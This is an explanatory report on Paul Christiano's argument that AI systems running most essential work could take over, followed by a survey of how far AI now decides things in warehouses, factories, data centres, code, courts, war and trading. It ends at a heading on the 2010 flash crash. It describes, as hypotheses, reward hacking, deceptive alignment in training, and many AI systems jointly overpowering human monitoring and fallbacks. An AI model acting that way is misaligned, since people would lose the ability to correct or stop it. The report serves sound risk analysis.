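# How broad deployment of AI in essential work could put AI systems in a position to disempower humanity

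## The argument and its parts

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems act to gain control and humanity permanently loses it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have proposed several ways this could happen. In one, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems because the systems do it well, until AI makes most decisions in many essential domains at once, a condition called broad deployment. An essential domain is an area of work that a society cannot do without for long, such as logistics, manufacturing, computing, law, finance or defence. The worry is that a society with broad deployment could not stop its AI systems if they turned against it.

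Paul Christiano gave the most direct statement of this argument in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to the first Alignment Workshop in San Francisco in February 2023. Eighty machine-learning researchers attended, according to the event's page, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has since advised the US government on testing advanced AI models, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He warned the workshop that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end". It described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely, though he said there were others.

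Christiano asked his audience to picture a world in which AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres. The AI systems also design and operate robots, write the large majority of all code, handle complicated litigation, make most trades and run most investment firms. They would fight any war. People still act in these domains, but they rely on AI systems to tell them what is happening and advise them on strategy. All of this is in place before anything bad happens. Christiano also thought it possible, but less likely, that a single AI system would scheme against a world still run by humans.

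His argument has three parts. First, AI systems will eventually be in a position to disempower humanity, unless people deliberately change how they deploy AI. Second, misaligned AI systems might be motivated to do it. Third, many of them might act at the same time, so people would face failures across many systems instead of just one. Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide what happens to it and to the resources it depends on. Takeover is disempowerment that AI systems bring about by acting to gain control. Being in a position to disempower humanity means only that the AI systems concerned would succeed if they all tried, whether or not any of them ever does.

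### How an AI system comes to have aims

Talk of a machine "wanting" or "trying" needs some explaining, and the place to start is how developers make these systems.

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weight. Nobody writes the rules that the network follows. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its broad knowledge. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't. The reward can come from people's opinions of an answer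 or from an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a mathematical result is correct.

Outcome-based training applies the same idea to actions. The model proposes an action, and someone carries it out, measures the result and decides how good it is. The algorithm then adjusts the model towards actions that score well. Nobody has to judge how the model reached its decision. Christiano expected developers to rely on this more as their own grasp of a domain weakened. He compared it to a breeder selecting an organism for how well it does, regardless of how it makes decisions.

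Developers also connect models to software that lets them plan and act over many steps, and a system that carries out a task in this way is called an agent. A chatbot can tell a traveller which flights leave on Tuesday, while an agent can also buy the ticket and book another flight if it notices that the airline has cancelled the first. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a stricter definition, under which a system must have objectives, use some model of how the world works to plan for them, and carry out the plans. This excludes a thermostat but includes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, even though AlphaGo's model of the world covers only the board. A system meets Carlsmith's definition if people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it forecasts the effects of its options and picks those that rate highly by some standard. It does not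 need anything like human desire, and words like "want" in the takeover argument do not have to imply any.

A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano described an aligned system as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. The definition concerns aims, so a medical system that misreads a blurred scan has only made a mistake, while one that reports every scan as healthy because healthy reports earned high marks in training is misaligned. Training can fail to correct a wrong aim because it acts on behaviour, and a system with the wrong aim can behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that aim.

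### Why AI systems would be able to take over

The claim about ability breaks down into four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems make most of the working decisions in many essential domains at once.
2. People no longer understand those domains well enough to follow what happens in them.
3. AI systems do most of the monitoring and enforcement, including the detection and correction of bad behaviour by other AI systems.
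4. AI systems run the infrastructure that anyone needs in order to get things done.
5. So if all these AI systems acted together to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed.

Christiano put no date on the first premise, and in 2023 he thought the world it describes was pretty different from the one he lived in. He pointed to growth. If the economic impact of AI doubles every year, it does not take very long to get from billions of dollars to trillions. (Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so about a decade.)

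The loss of understanding comes partly from the fact that AI systems have seen far more data about their domain than any person has, think quickly, and are very numerous. At present, a team that deploys an AI system often has to understand it quite well, but AI may take over the work of deployment too. When a listener objected, Christiano agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human labour went into each deployment. He also granted that most people already live among things they can't explain, and said that he wouldn't know what was going on in an Amazon warehouse. But somebody at Amazon does know, while in his scenario there may be nobody who understands what the AI systems are doing.

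People hand monitoring to AI because decisions come too fast for them, and because in a conflict one side will often complicate the situation on purpose. Christiano expected this to extend to ordinary law enforcement and to war. One safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an AI system's action before it takes effect, but that person offers less protection if they need a second AI system to interpret the first one's request. Intervening also becomes harder if AI systems run infrastructure. Shutting down a misbehaving system takes communications, electricity and computers, and if AI systems run all of these, people need a fallback, which is a way to keep an essential service going without the AI system that normally runs it.

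In this argument, AI systems would get their power from controlling enforcement and infrastructure. People's lack of understanding would mainly deprive them of warning, since even people who fully understood the systems would lose if they had no control over either. Showing that humans can keep up with what AI systems are doing therefore weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Evidence of good fallbacks, or of police and armies that can function without AI, would weaken it more.

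Christiano told Filan he thought it was fair to compare a misaligned AI system to a bad employee, as people often do, except that there would be ten bad employees for every human. In his example, there are 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability, and the AI systems also run most of the militaries that matter. People might still find some arrangement that thwarts the AI systems, but Christiano's best guess was that the AI majority would get its way.

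### Why the claim holds even if things go well

AI systems could reach this position without anything going wrong. Christiano told the workshop that his optimistic futures also include a point at which AI systems, acting collectively, could take over, but in those futures they don't. People let AI systems into that position only once they are confident that the systems would not try. The evidence may have shown that the worry was, in his words, "just crazy talk", or the worry may have been justified and researchers have dealt with it. In either case, good AI systems then help to keep bad ones in check.

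Armed forces are in a similar position. They could usually depose a country's civilian leaders if every soldier joined in, but that alone is no reason to expect a coup. The risk depends on whether the soldiers are loyal and what keeps them so. This is why Christiano said the striking claim in his talk was that misaligned AI systems may plausibly want to take over, and did not regard the claim about their ability to do so as the "spicy" part. Putting AI systems in charge of everything that matters would give them that ability more or less automatically, but it takes separate evidence to show that they would want to use it.

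The modest claim still implies that people in Christiano's good future can no longer count on a takeover attempt failing. They are safe because their AI systems do not attempt one. Their safety therefore depends on correctly judging the systems' aims, which are hard to observe. Protecting people even if that judgement is wrong requires keeping at least one of the premises from coming true.

### The power-grid objection

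An audience member asked whether humanity was already in this position, suggesting that a large fraction of people would die if the power grid went out now. Someone then brought up PID controllers, the simple feedback devices that hold a temperature or speed steady in industrial machinery. Christiano largely accepted the point and added that one could imagine everyone dying if all the cars failed.

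He answered by narrowing the claim to AI systems that developers produce in a certain way, especially the most sophisticated ones, rather than every electronic device. In early 2023 he thought people would probably be OK if all deep-learning systems (those built on large neural networks) turned on humanity at once, but he wasn't certain, because it depended on how smart the systems were about it. He expected it to become less and less plausible that people would be OK as the best systems improve.

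Carlsmith had explained two years earlier why the machines Christiano had in mind should worry people more than the grid does. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread, and it has no plan for defeating the people who contain it. A strategically capable agent that seeks power would work against the clean-up. Carlsmith thought pathogens and computer viruses come closer, but they too lack the relevant sort of agency and intelligence.

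When engineers look for the fault that caused a grid blackout, the fault does not change in response to their search. An agent with its own aims could conceal what it had done, or restore power only to those who cooperated. A long blackout might well kill more people than some takeovers would, but it would not amount to disempowerment, because the survivors would still decide what to rebuild.

The objection is right that a system isn't in a position to disempower humanity just because stopping it would do great harm, since that is already true of the electric grid. A better test is whether the AI systems could keep control against people who were working to take it back. Dependence matters to this test too, because the more people depend on the systems, the more harm they would suffer by switching them off.

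### How much confidence the argument deserves

On motive, Christiano described two ways training might go wrong. One is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the way people measure success. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a system with some unrelated goal behaves well during training so that training will not change it. As for simultaneous action, he thought a single misbehaving system would generally not be a problem, since other AI systems would oppose it or alert people. He was concerned about correlated failure, in which many systems fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause.

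He called these outcomes fairly plausible and put their probability at "tens of percent", but did not claim that any of this was very likely. He gave no calculation or date, so the figure is better read as a measure of how seriously he took the scenario than as a forecast. He also thought that if the phenomenon was real, there was a very good chance of fairly compelling laboratory demonstrations.

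Christiano said that one could cut out almost every single thing in his talk and still be left with some risk, because each factor just makes the situation a little worse. The exceptions are that there is no takeover if no AI system ever tries, or if all of them together would fail, whatever the other factors. Carlsmith instead built his case as a chain of six premises, each with a rough probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. He arrived at about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. If any of his premises is false, the catastrophe he describes does not happen. In Christiano's argument, removing a factor usually only lowers the risk. If people kept a good understanding of their factories and courts, for example, the risk would fall, but he did not estimate by how much. This makes his argument harder to refute, but also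 less useful to anyone who wants to know how much a particular safeguard would help.

Christiano has since grown more worried about the near future. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", chiefly because AI systems may soon automate AI research. That November he put the risk of takeover over the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He gave "maybe 20 percent" to a wider outcome, in which misalignment within a year leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of collateral damage, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026). In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance that AI will be powerful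 enough within a year to overthrow the government at one in three if nothing slows development.

The one-in-three figure is about what AI systems could do, while the 10% is about what they will do. Dividing the 10% by the one-in-three figure would not give the chance that capable systems try, because only the one-in-three figure assumes that nothing slows development. Christiano also told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, broad deployment is one way for AI systems to reach a position to disempower humanity, but it may not be necessary.

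## How much essential work AI does now

Broad deployment, the first premise of the argument, had not arrived by December 2026. Some domains have moved a long way towards it and others have barely started, and the usual figures for robots installed or chatbots used are a poor guide to which is which. For this argument it matters who makes each decision and whether anyone can check it. A scale of four steps is enough to keep track:

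1. AI advises, and a person decides and acts.
2. AI acts after a person approves.
3. AI acts, and people audit the results afterwards.
4. AI acts, and no person could do or check the work.

At step 1, a company's AI system flags invoices that look suspicious. At step 2, it prepares the payments and a clerk releases them. At step 3, it makes the payments itself, and an auditor checks a sample at the end of the month. At step 4, the payments depend on calculations so large or strange that no auditor could tell whether they were right. The company can move between steps 1, 2 and 3 in either direction by changing a rule. Step 4 depends on what people are able to do, so the company can reach it without deciding to. For example, the clerk may keep approving payments long after losing the ability to judge them.

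An estimate of how much essential work AI does should count only systems that learned their behavior through training. Much of what companies call AI is ordinary automation, in which a machine follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Ordinary automation can break down, and a society can come to depend on it, but it can't pick up an unintended aim in training because it isn't trained. Many machines combine the two, which makes them harder to classify.

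### Warehouses

Christiano's example of a place he didn't understand was an Amazon warehouse. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, and that its robots worked in more than 300 facilities. The robots now assist with about 75% of its deliveries worldwide, according to The Independent, alongside a workforce of about 1.56 million people. BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* explains that a robot that carries a shelf to a worker has assisted with the order, even if the worker then picks, checks and packs everything in it, so the 75% is not the share of the work that machines have taken over.

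Most of Amazon's million robots carry shelves. Amazon acquired the design when it bought a company called Kiva in 2012. A low robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and brings it to a person at a workstation, who no longer has to walk the aisles. Scott Dresser, a vice-president of Amazon's robotics business, said in an October 2026 interview that the company has only a few thousand robot arms that can grasp a product or a parcel. The Chinese business site Huxiu summarised the interview in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon expects to more than double the number of these arms during 2026.

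The software that directs the fleet is more relevant to the takeover argument than the robots. Until recently, the best methods for routing many robots at once were rules that programmers wrote by hand. In one such method, the program plans the robots' paths in order of priority, and each new path must avoid those already planned. In *DeepFleet* (2025), researchers at Amazon Robotics tried learned models instead. They trained four neural networks on records of real robot movements, using up to about five million robot-hours for one of them. They then tested how well each network could predict what the robots on a floor would do over the next 60 seconds. The test covered seven days on seven warehouse floors that were not in the training data.

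The network that did best on most measures used data on each robot and its near neighbours. Its predicted paths were an average of 8.7 metres from the true ones after the researchers aligned the two in time, and its estimate of how much time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%. A network about nine times as large, which treated the whole floor as an image, was off by 187% on congestion. In its announcement, Amazon credits DeepFleet with cutting the fleet's travel time by 10%, but the experiments measured only prediction, and the researchers wrote that they "eventually hope" to use the models beyond simulation. As BTW Media points out, Amazon has published no before-and-after comparison of working sites.

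No person could steer thousands of robots in real time, whether the software that does it is learned or hand-written. But anyone can see whether the shelves arrive and whether the robots have jammed. Moving goods therefore belongs at step 3, although much of the work is ordinary automation.

Picking up the goods is harder. Amazon's first large success at this was Robin, a robotic arm that takes parcels one at a time from a pile. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a learned model that ranks Robin's possible grasps by how likely they are to work. According to BTW Media, a trial across the fleet assigned about 1.16 million picks to each of two methods. The learned ranking succeeded 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% for a simple rule that favoured parcels near the centre. Robin handles so many parcels that even this small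 gain prevents many from being dropped.

*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a robot built to find and pull out loose items from crowded fabric shelves. Unlike parcels, these items don't have labels or regular shapes. BTW Media analyzed the trial's figures for January to March 2025, when the robot received 6,561 requests. It attempted 5,157 of them and got the item out 4,690 times, which is 91% of the attempts but only 71% of the requests. For most of the remaining requests, the system found no safe way to make the pick and passed the job to a person.

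Putting items onto the shelves is even further from automation. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people do this by hand for Amazon more than 14 billion times a year, while the robots it describes had done it 500,000 times in total. A person still checked each item for damage and fed it into the system, with one person serving three robots. In March 2025, according to BTW Media, the robots averaged 224 items an hour and people on the same floor averaged 243. These are trial figures from more than a year ago, and Huxiu reports that Amazon will expand its use of the robots, called Vulcan, in 2027. For now, Amazon could easily fall back on people if its robot arms failed, because hundreds of thousands of its employees do the same job every day.

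Software decides which shelf comes to which warehouse worker, and when, while the worker handles the item and uses some judgement about it. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, told Ars Technica that a robot working right beside people can "dictate the pace of work" (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*). Machines took over much of the coordination in warehouses years before they could reliably pick up a bottle of shampoo, a change that a count of jobs lost would miss.

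Managers still oversee the software, and AI mostly advises them. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Eluna as an AI agent that helps the people running a site make better-informed decisions, which puts it at step 1. (Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, on the same day and stopped using it after about four months.) By June 2026 Amazon had a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The prompts make the robot easier to instruct, but people still give the instructions.

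### Factories

Factories have far more robots than warehouses do, and decades of experience running them. The worldwide stock of factory robots reached five million in 2025, up 9% in a year, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). These counts don't separate robots that learned their tasks from robots that repeat a programmed motion such as a weld.

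China's "dark factories" are the plants that look most like Christiano's scenario. They run with so few people that they could leave the lights off. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026) describes a visit to one in Shenyang that makes machine tools. At ten at night, Wu and Hong saw almost nobody there. Driverless carts brought metal parts to more than a dozen large milling machines, and robot arms clamped the parts in place. Workers there used to mind one or two machines each and load them by hand. A manager said the automated line had raised productivity by 50%.

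The jobs that Wu and Hong credit to AI algorithms at the Shenyang plant are spotting open flames and people smoking, and raising the alarm. This is advice, at step 1. They describe the production line as automated and "driven by data", which could include some learned software but equally fits ordinary automation. At a mining company's ore-processing plant, robots patrol and sweep the floor, but staff still control the whole process from a room two kilometres away.

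More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers now use AI in some form. The government counts over 56,000 factories at the basic level of its "smart factory" scheme, about 500 at the second-highest level and 15 at the top. A manufacturer can count toward the 30% by using a single AI camera to look for scratches, so the figure shows how widespread AI use is but reveals little about what AI decides in those factories.

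### Data centres

Christiano told the workshop that even a data centre run by people felt to him a little like a living thing, because it somehow recovers when something injures it and he doesn't totally understand how. Most of that recovery is ordinary automation. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma et al., 2015) describes the software that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines, monitors them and restarts the ones that fail. Engineers wrote its rules. If a machine fails, the software moves its work to other machines within moments, and a technician replaces the broken part later.

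Data centre cooling is a clear case of learned control, and of a system moving from recommending actions to taking them. From 2016 Google used neural networks to recommend settings for the pumps and chillers at some of its data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent its choice directly to the plant. The local control system checked each instruction against limits set by the operators. The operators could take back control at any time, and hand-written rules would then run the plant. Energy savings averaged around 30%.

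Google went from step 1 to step 3 in about two years and kept a fallback. The approval step was still technically workable, but operators found that applying the recommendations by hand took too much effort, and the system's record was good enough that they felt safe removing the step.

AI can also write rules for running a data centre. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes how a system built on language models searched for a better way to assign jobs to Google's machines and found a short formula that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. Google preferred this to a neural network that would have made the assignments directly, partly because engineers could read the formula and fix it if it went wrong. Although an AI system invented the formula, the formula itself is ordinary automation.

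The amount of computing that people or software must manage is growing quickly. Amazon told its shareholders in April 2026 that its cloud business had added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expected to double its total capacity by the end of 2027.

### Software and freelance work

Software has changed more than any other domain here. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The same month, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI also wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

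The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted who wrote the code and Google DeepMind counted who guided it. An engineer who asks for a feature, rejects two attempts and accepts a third has made the important decisions, even though an AI system typed every line. The 88% of Google DeepMind's changes that a person guided are mostly step 2 on the scale. The other 12% or so went through without a person steering them, which is closer to step 3. Both companies build AI, so they are likely to be well ahead of a bank or a hospital in using it. Whether engineers still understand what they approve is a separate matter, as is AI's growing share of AI research.

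Amazon's letter describes a new engine that runs AI models for its cloud customers, an example of software that other businesses depend on. Amazon would normally give the job to about 40 people for a year, but six engineers built the engine in 76 days using the company's own coding agent. If the estimate of 40 people is fair, they used about a thirtieth of the labour. Amazon sells the coding agent and chose six very skilled engineers, so an ordinary team would probably save less labour. The engineers still chose the design and answered for the result, but each was responsible for far more software than an engineer used to be.

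*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agents get the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and people judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

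A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is startling. However, the index leaves out work that depends on a team or on back-and-forth with a client, as many jobs do. It also measures what agents can do when given a project, not how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers. The agents still fail on more than half the projects, so a client who wants to rely on one has to check what it delivers, which keeps most such work at step 2 for now.

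### Litigation

Courts have accepted one kind of learned system for well over a decade. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for the relevant ones it must hand over, a stage called discovery. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), US magistrate judge Andrew Peck approved a method in which lawyers label a sample of documents, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers then test samples of the documents it set aside. This is step 3, with an audit that both sides can argue about before a judge.

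Language models brought AI into legal drafting, where the checks turned out to be weaker than they looked. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Such filings continued, and by the end of 2025 legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed several hundred decisions in which a court dealt with invented material. In one English case that the High Court decided together with *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI.

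Two US federal judges issued court orders that contained serious errors, then withdrew them. In October 2025 the judges acknowledged to the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to help draft the orders.

Each of these documents carried the signature of somebody responsible for it. US federal rules treat a lawyer's signature as a promise that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, so litigation is at step 2 by law. The approvals failed even though anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case exists, which is discouraging for approvals that require harder checks. Opponents and judges did catch these errors, but litigation gives them a strong reason to look for mistakes, and few other domains have a similar built-in incentive.

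Courts have no record of who or what drafted a filing, so the known cases are better evidence of carelessness than of how much legal work AI now does. Nothing in them suggests that AI systems are handling complicated litigation in Christiano's sense, which would mean choosing the strategy as well as writing the documents.

### War

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The US military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many officers can work at once and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

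One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

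The public record shows that the US military used an AI system for targeting on a large scale, and that one US strike in that war hit a school. It does not show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the officer who approved the strike saw, or how long they had. If the intelligence files still listed the building as a military site, people working without AI could have made the same error. In that case, AI might have contributed only by speeding up the process, leaving less time for someone to notice that the files were old. The Pentagon's findings could answer some of these questions.

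Amodei's description puts Maven at step 2. But an approving officer only adds safety if they have time to think and information the system lacks. An officer who looks at the same old photograph will probably approve the same mistake. Minab shows a government using AI in decisions to kill, where the stakes are high, within a few years of the technology becoming capable enough. It doesn't show that AI systems fight wars, since people chose to start this one and set its aims.

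### How quickly the rest could follow

Christiano's remark about doubling assumes a start at $1 billion, from which reaching $1 trillion would take ten yearly doublings. AI revenue is already well past that starting point. Amazon's letter put the annual revenue rates of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $30 billion each in early 2026. From a combined $60 billion, $1 trillion is about four doublings away, so revenue would reach it in 2030 if it doubled every year, or in 2034 if it doubled every two years.

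A trillion dollars a year would still be less than 1% of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion. Revenue is also a loose measure of how much AI decides, because a company might pay a great deal for AI that only advises, or very little for a program that sets the pace of an entire warehouse. A small industry can become enormous within a decade if it keeps doubling, but this arithmetic is no reason to think that it will.

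The stock of machinery grows much more slowly. At 9% a year, the world's stock of factory robots takes eight years to double and would take about 80 to grow a thousandfold. But AI systems can make decisions without new robots. A company can install new software on machines it already owns, or use it to direct people, as Amazon does, so the slow growth of machinery is not a firm limit on the first premise.

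*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the best-known case that broad deployment of AI will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes, each with its own limits on speed: advances in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption, when people change how they work. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train its staff and satisfy a regulator before using it.

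Their evidence is strongest where mistakes do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal sentencing and child protection, and found that most still relied on simple statistical formulas decades old. When organisations do adopt something more complex, it can fail in ways that testing did not reveal. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could not safely learn by trial and error.

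They also think that adoption looks faster than it is. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They distrust test scores too. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests recall, which language models are good at, and leaves out most of a lawyer's daily work.

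They compare AI to electricity. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because the gains came only after owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. Amazon uses the same comparison in its letter to shareholders to argue that AI will spread quickly, saying that electricity took 40 years and AI "appears to be moving ten times faster". At that rate, a transition that began with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would be complete by November 2026. But people in Amazon's own warehouses still put away 14 billion items a year by hand, which suggests the transition will take longer.

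Automation in warehouses and factories has gone much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Amazon has used robots in its warehouses for 14 years. Like the factory owners, it now designs buildings around the new machines, including one in Shreveport, Louisiana, that needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff than usual. Litigation also fits their account fairly well, since lawyers adopted AI tools quickly but the law still requires a person to sign court filings.

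Within a few years, AI went from helping programmers to writing most of the code at leading companies, which does not fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. They could answer that code is a special case because programmers can easily test it and undo mistakes. In 2025, they also judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest. The sixteenfold rise in Remote Labor Index scores also challenges their view, because the index uses the kind of realistic work that they complain most tests leave out. However, the index measures ability, which they expected to advance faster than adoption.

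War is the hardest case for their prediction that slow adoption would remain the norm in tasks with serious consequences. They argue that regulation is mostly what keeps adoption slow, including new rules made after something goes wrong, such as the trading curbs that followed the 2010 Flash Crash. But an army at war largely regulates itself and has to keep up with an enemy. Maven suggests that high stakes don't slow adoption unless some institution is both able and willing to make an organisation wait.

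Eighteen months is a short time to judge a forecast about decades, and they called their view a median outcome without giving probabilities. Even if they are right, that doesn't refute Christiano's argument, because he gave no date. If AI spreads slowly, the first premise would come true later. The delay would be valuable because people would have more time to learn whether they can trust these systems before depending on them, and more chances to keep a fallback working.

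No domain as a whole has reached step 4.

| Domain | Place on the scale in late 2026 | What keeps it there |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | Step 3 for moving goods; step 1 for site management; people do most picking and stowing | Robot arms still hand many items to people |
| Factories | Mostly ordinary automation; learned systems largely at step 1 | Staff control near-empty plants remotely |
| Data centres | Step 3 for cooling where Google uses learned control; ordinary automation for most workloads and recovery | Operators can take over, and hand-written rules can run the cooling |
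| Software | Step 2 at leading AI companies, with some work at step 3 | People steer or contribute to most changes |
| Litigation | Step 3 for sorting documents; step 2 for filings | A lawyer must sign and can face penalties |
| War | Officially step 2 for targeting | A person makes the final decision, but how carefully is not public |

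## What automated trading shows

Machines have acted faster than people can follow for longer in finance than in any other essential domain. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems make most trades and run most investment firms, and computer programs already make most of the trades in US shares. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes how people lost one part of the business. Jonathan Hall is an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England group that watches for threats to the UK financial system. As a young trader, he prepared several possible trades before the US jobs figures came out, then raced to place the right one. He said no sensible human now believes they can reliably make money that way.

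Machines took over trading without anyone having to decide that they should. Hall explained that investors move money to whoever earns the best returns, so wherever programs outperform people, the people run out of capital and leave. The same could happen in any domain where competition is strong and speed is an advantage.

### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

A fixed-rule algorithm is ordinary automation, such as a program that sells a hundred shares a minute until none are left. A learned trading model gets its behaviour from training on past prices and other data. An autonomous agent, usually built on a language model, can read the news, choose a strategy and place the orders itself. Learned models and agents matter most to the takeover argument because only they are trained.

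In 2016 the US Congressional Research Service put high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at about 55% of trading in US shares and 40% in Europe. Other programs split up large orders from pension funds and similar investors, so the full share of automated trading is higher. Trading records don't show whether the program behind an order was written by hand or trained on data, so learned models are hard to count. Hall's understanding in 2024 was that firms used deep learning to look for promising trades but then traded with more predictable, conventional algorithms. If so, learned models may influence many trades but place few orders themselves.

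Much investment also follows fixed rules. By the end of 2023, according to the research firm Morningstar, US funds that track an index held slightly more money than funds whose managers choose what to buy. In investment, AI mostly gives advice. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions.

Agents that act on their own are much rarer. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, published a survey of firms' use of agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set limits. 22% had given agents "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had given them broad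 autonomy. These groups overlap, and the percentages are shares of firms across financial services, not shares of trades.

Professional traders don't expect agents to replace them soon. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that they cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in that answer, but *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) found something similar in a survey of firms, nearly half of which had generative AI in production, with little autonomy. Cryptocurrency trading may move to agents sooner. Alex Svanevik, who runs the data company Nansen, said in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028.

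High-speed trading is at step 3 on the four-step scale. People can't trade that fast, but they can check afterwards what a program bought, what it paid and whether it made money. Two accidents, both involving fixed-rule programs, show how much can go wrong before anyone checks.

### The flash crash of 2010

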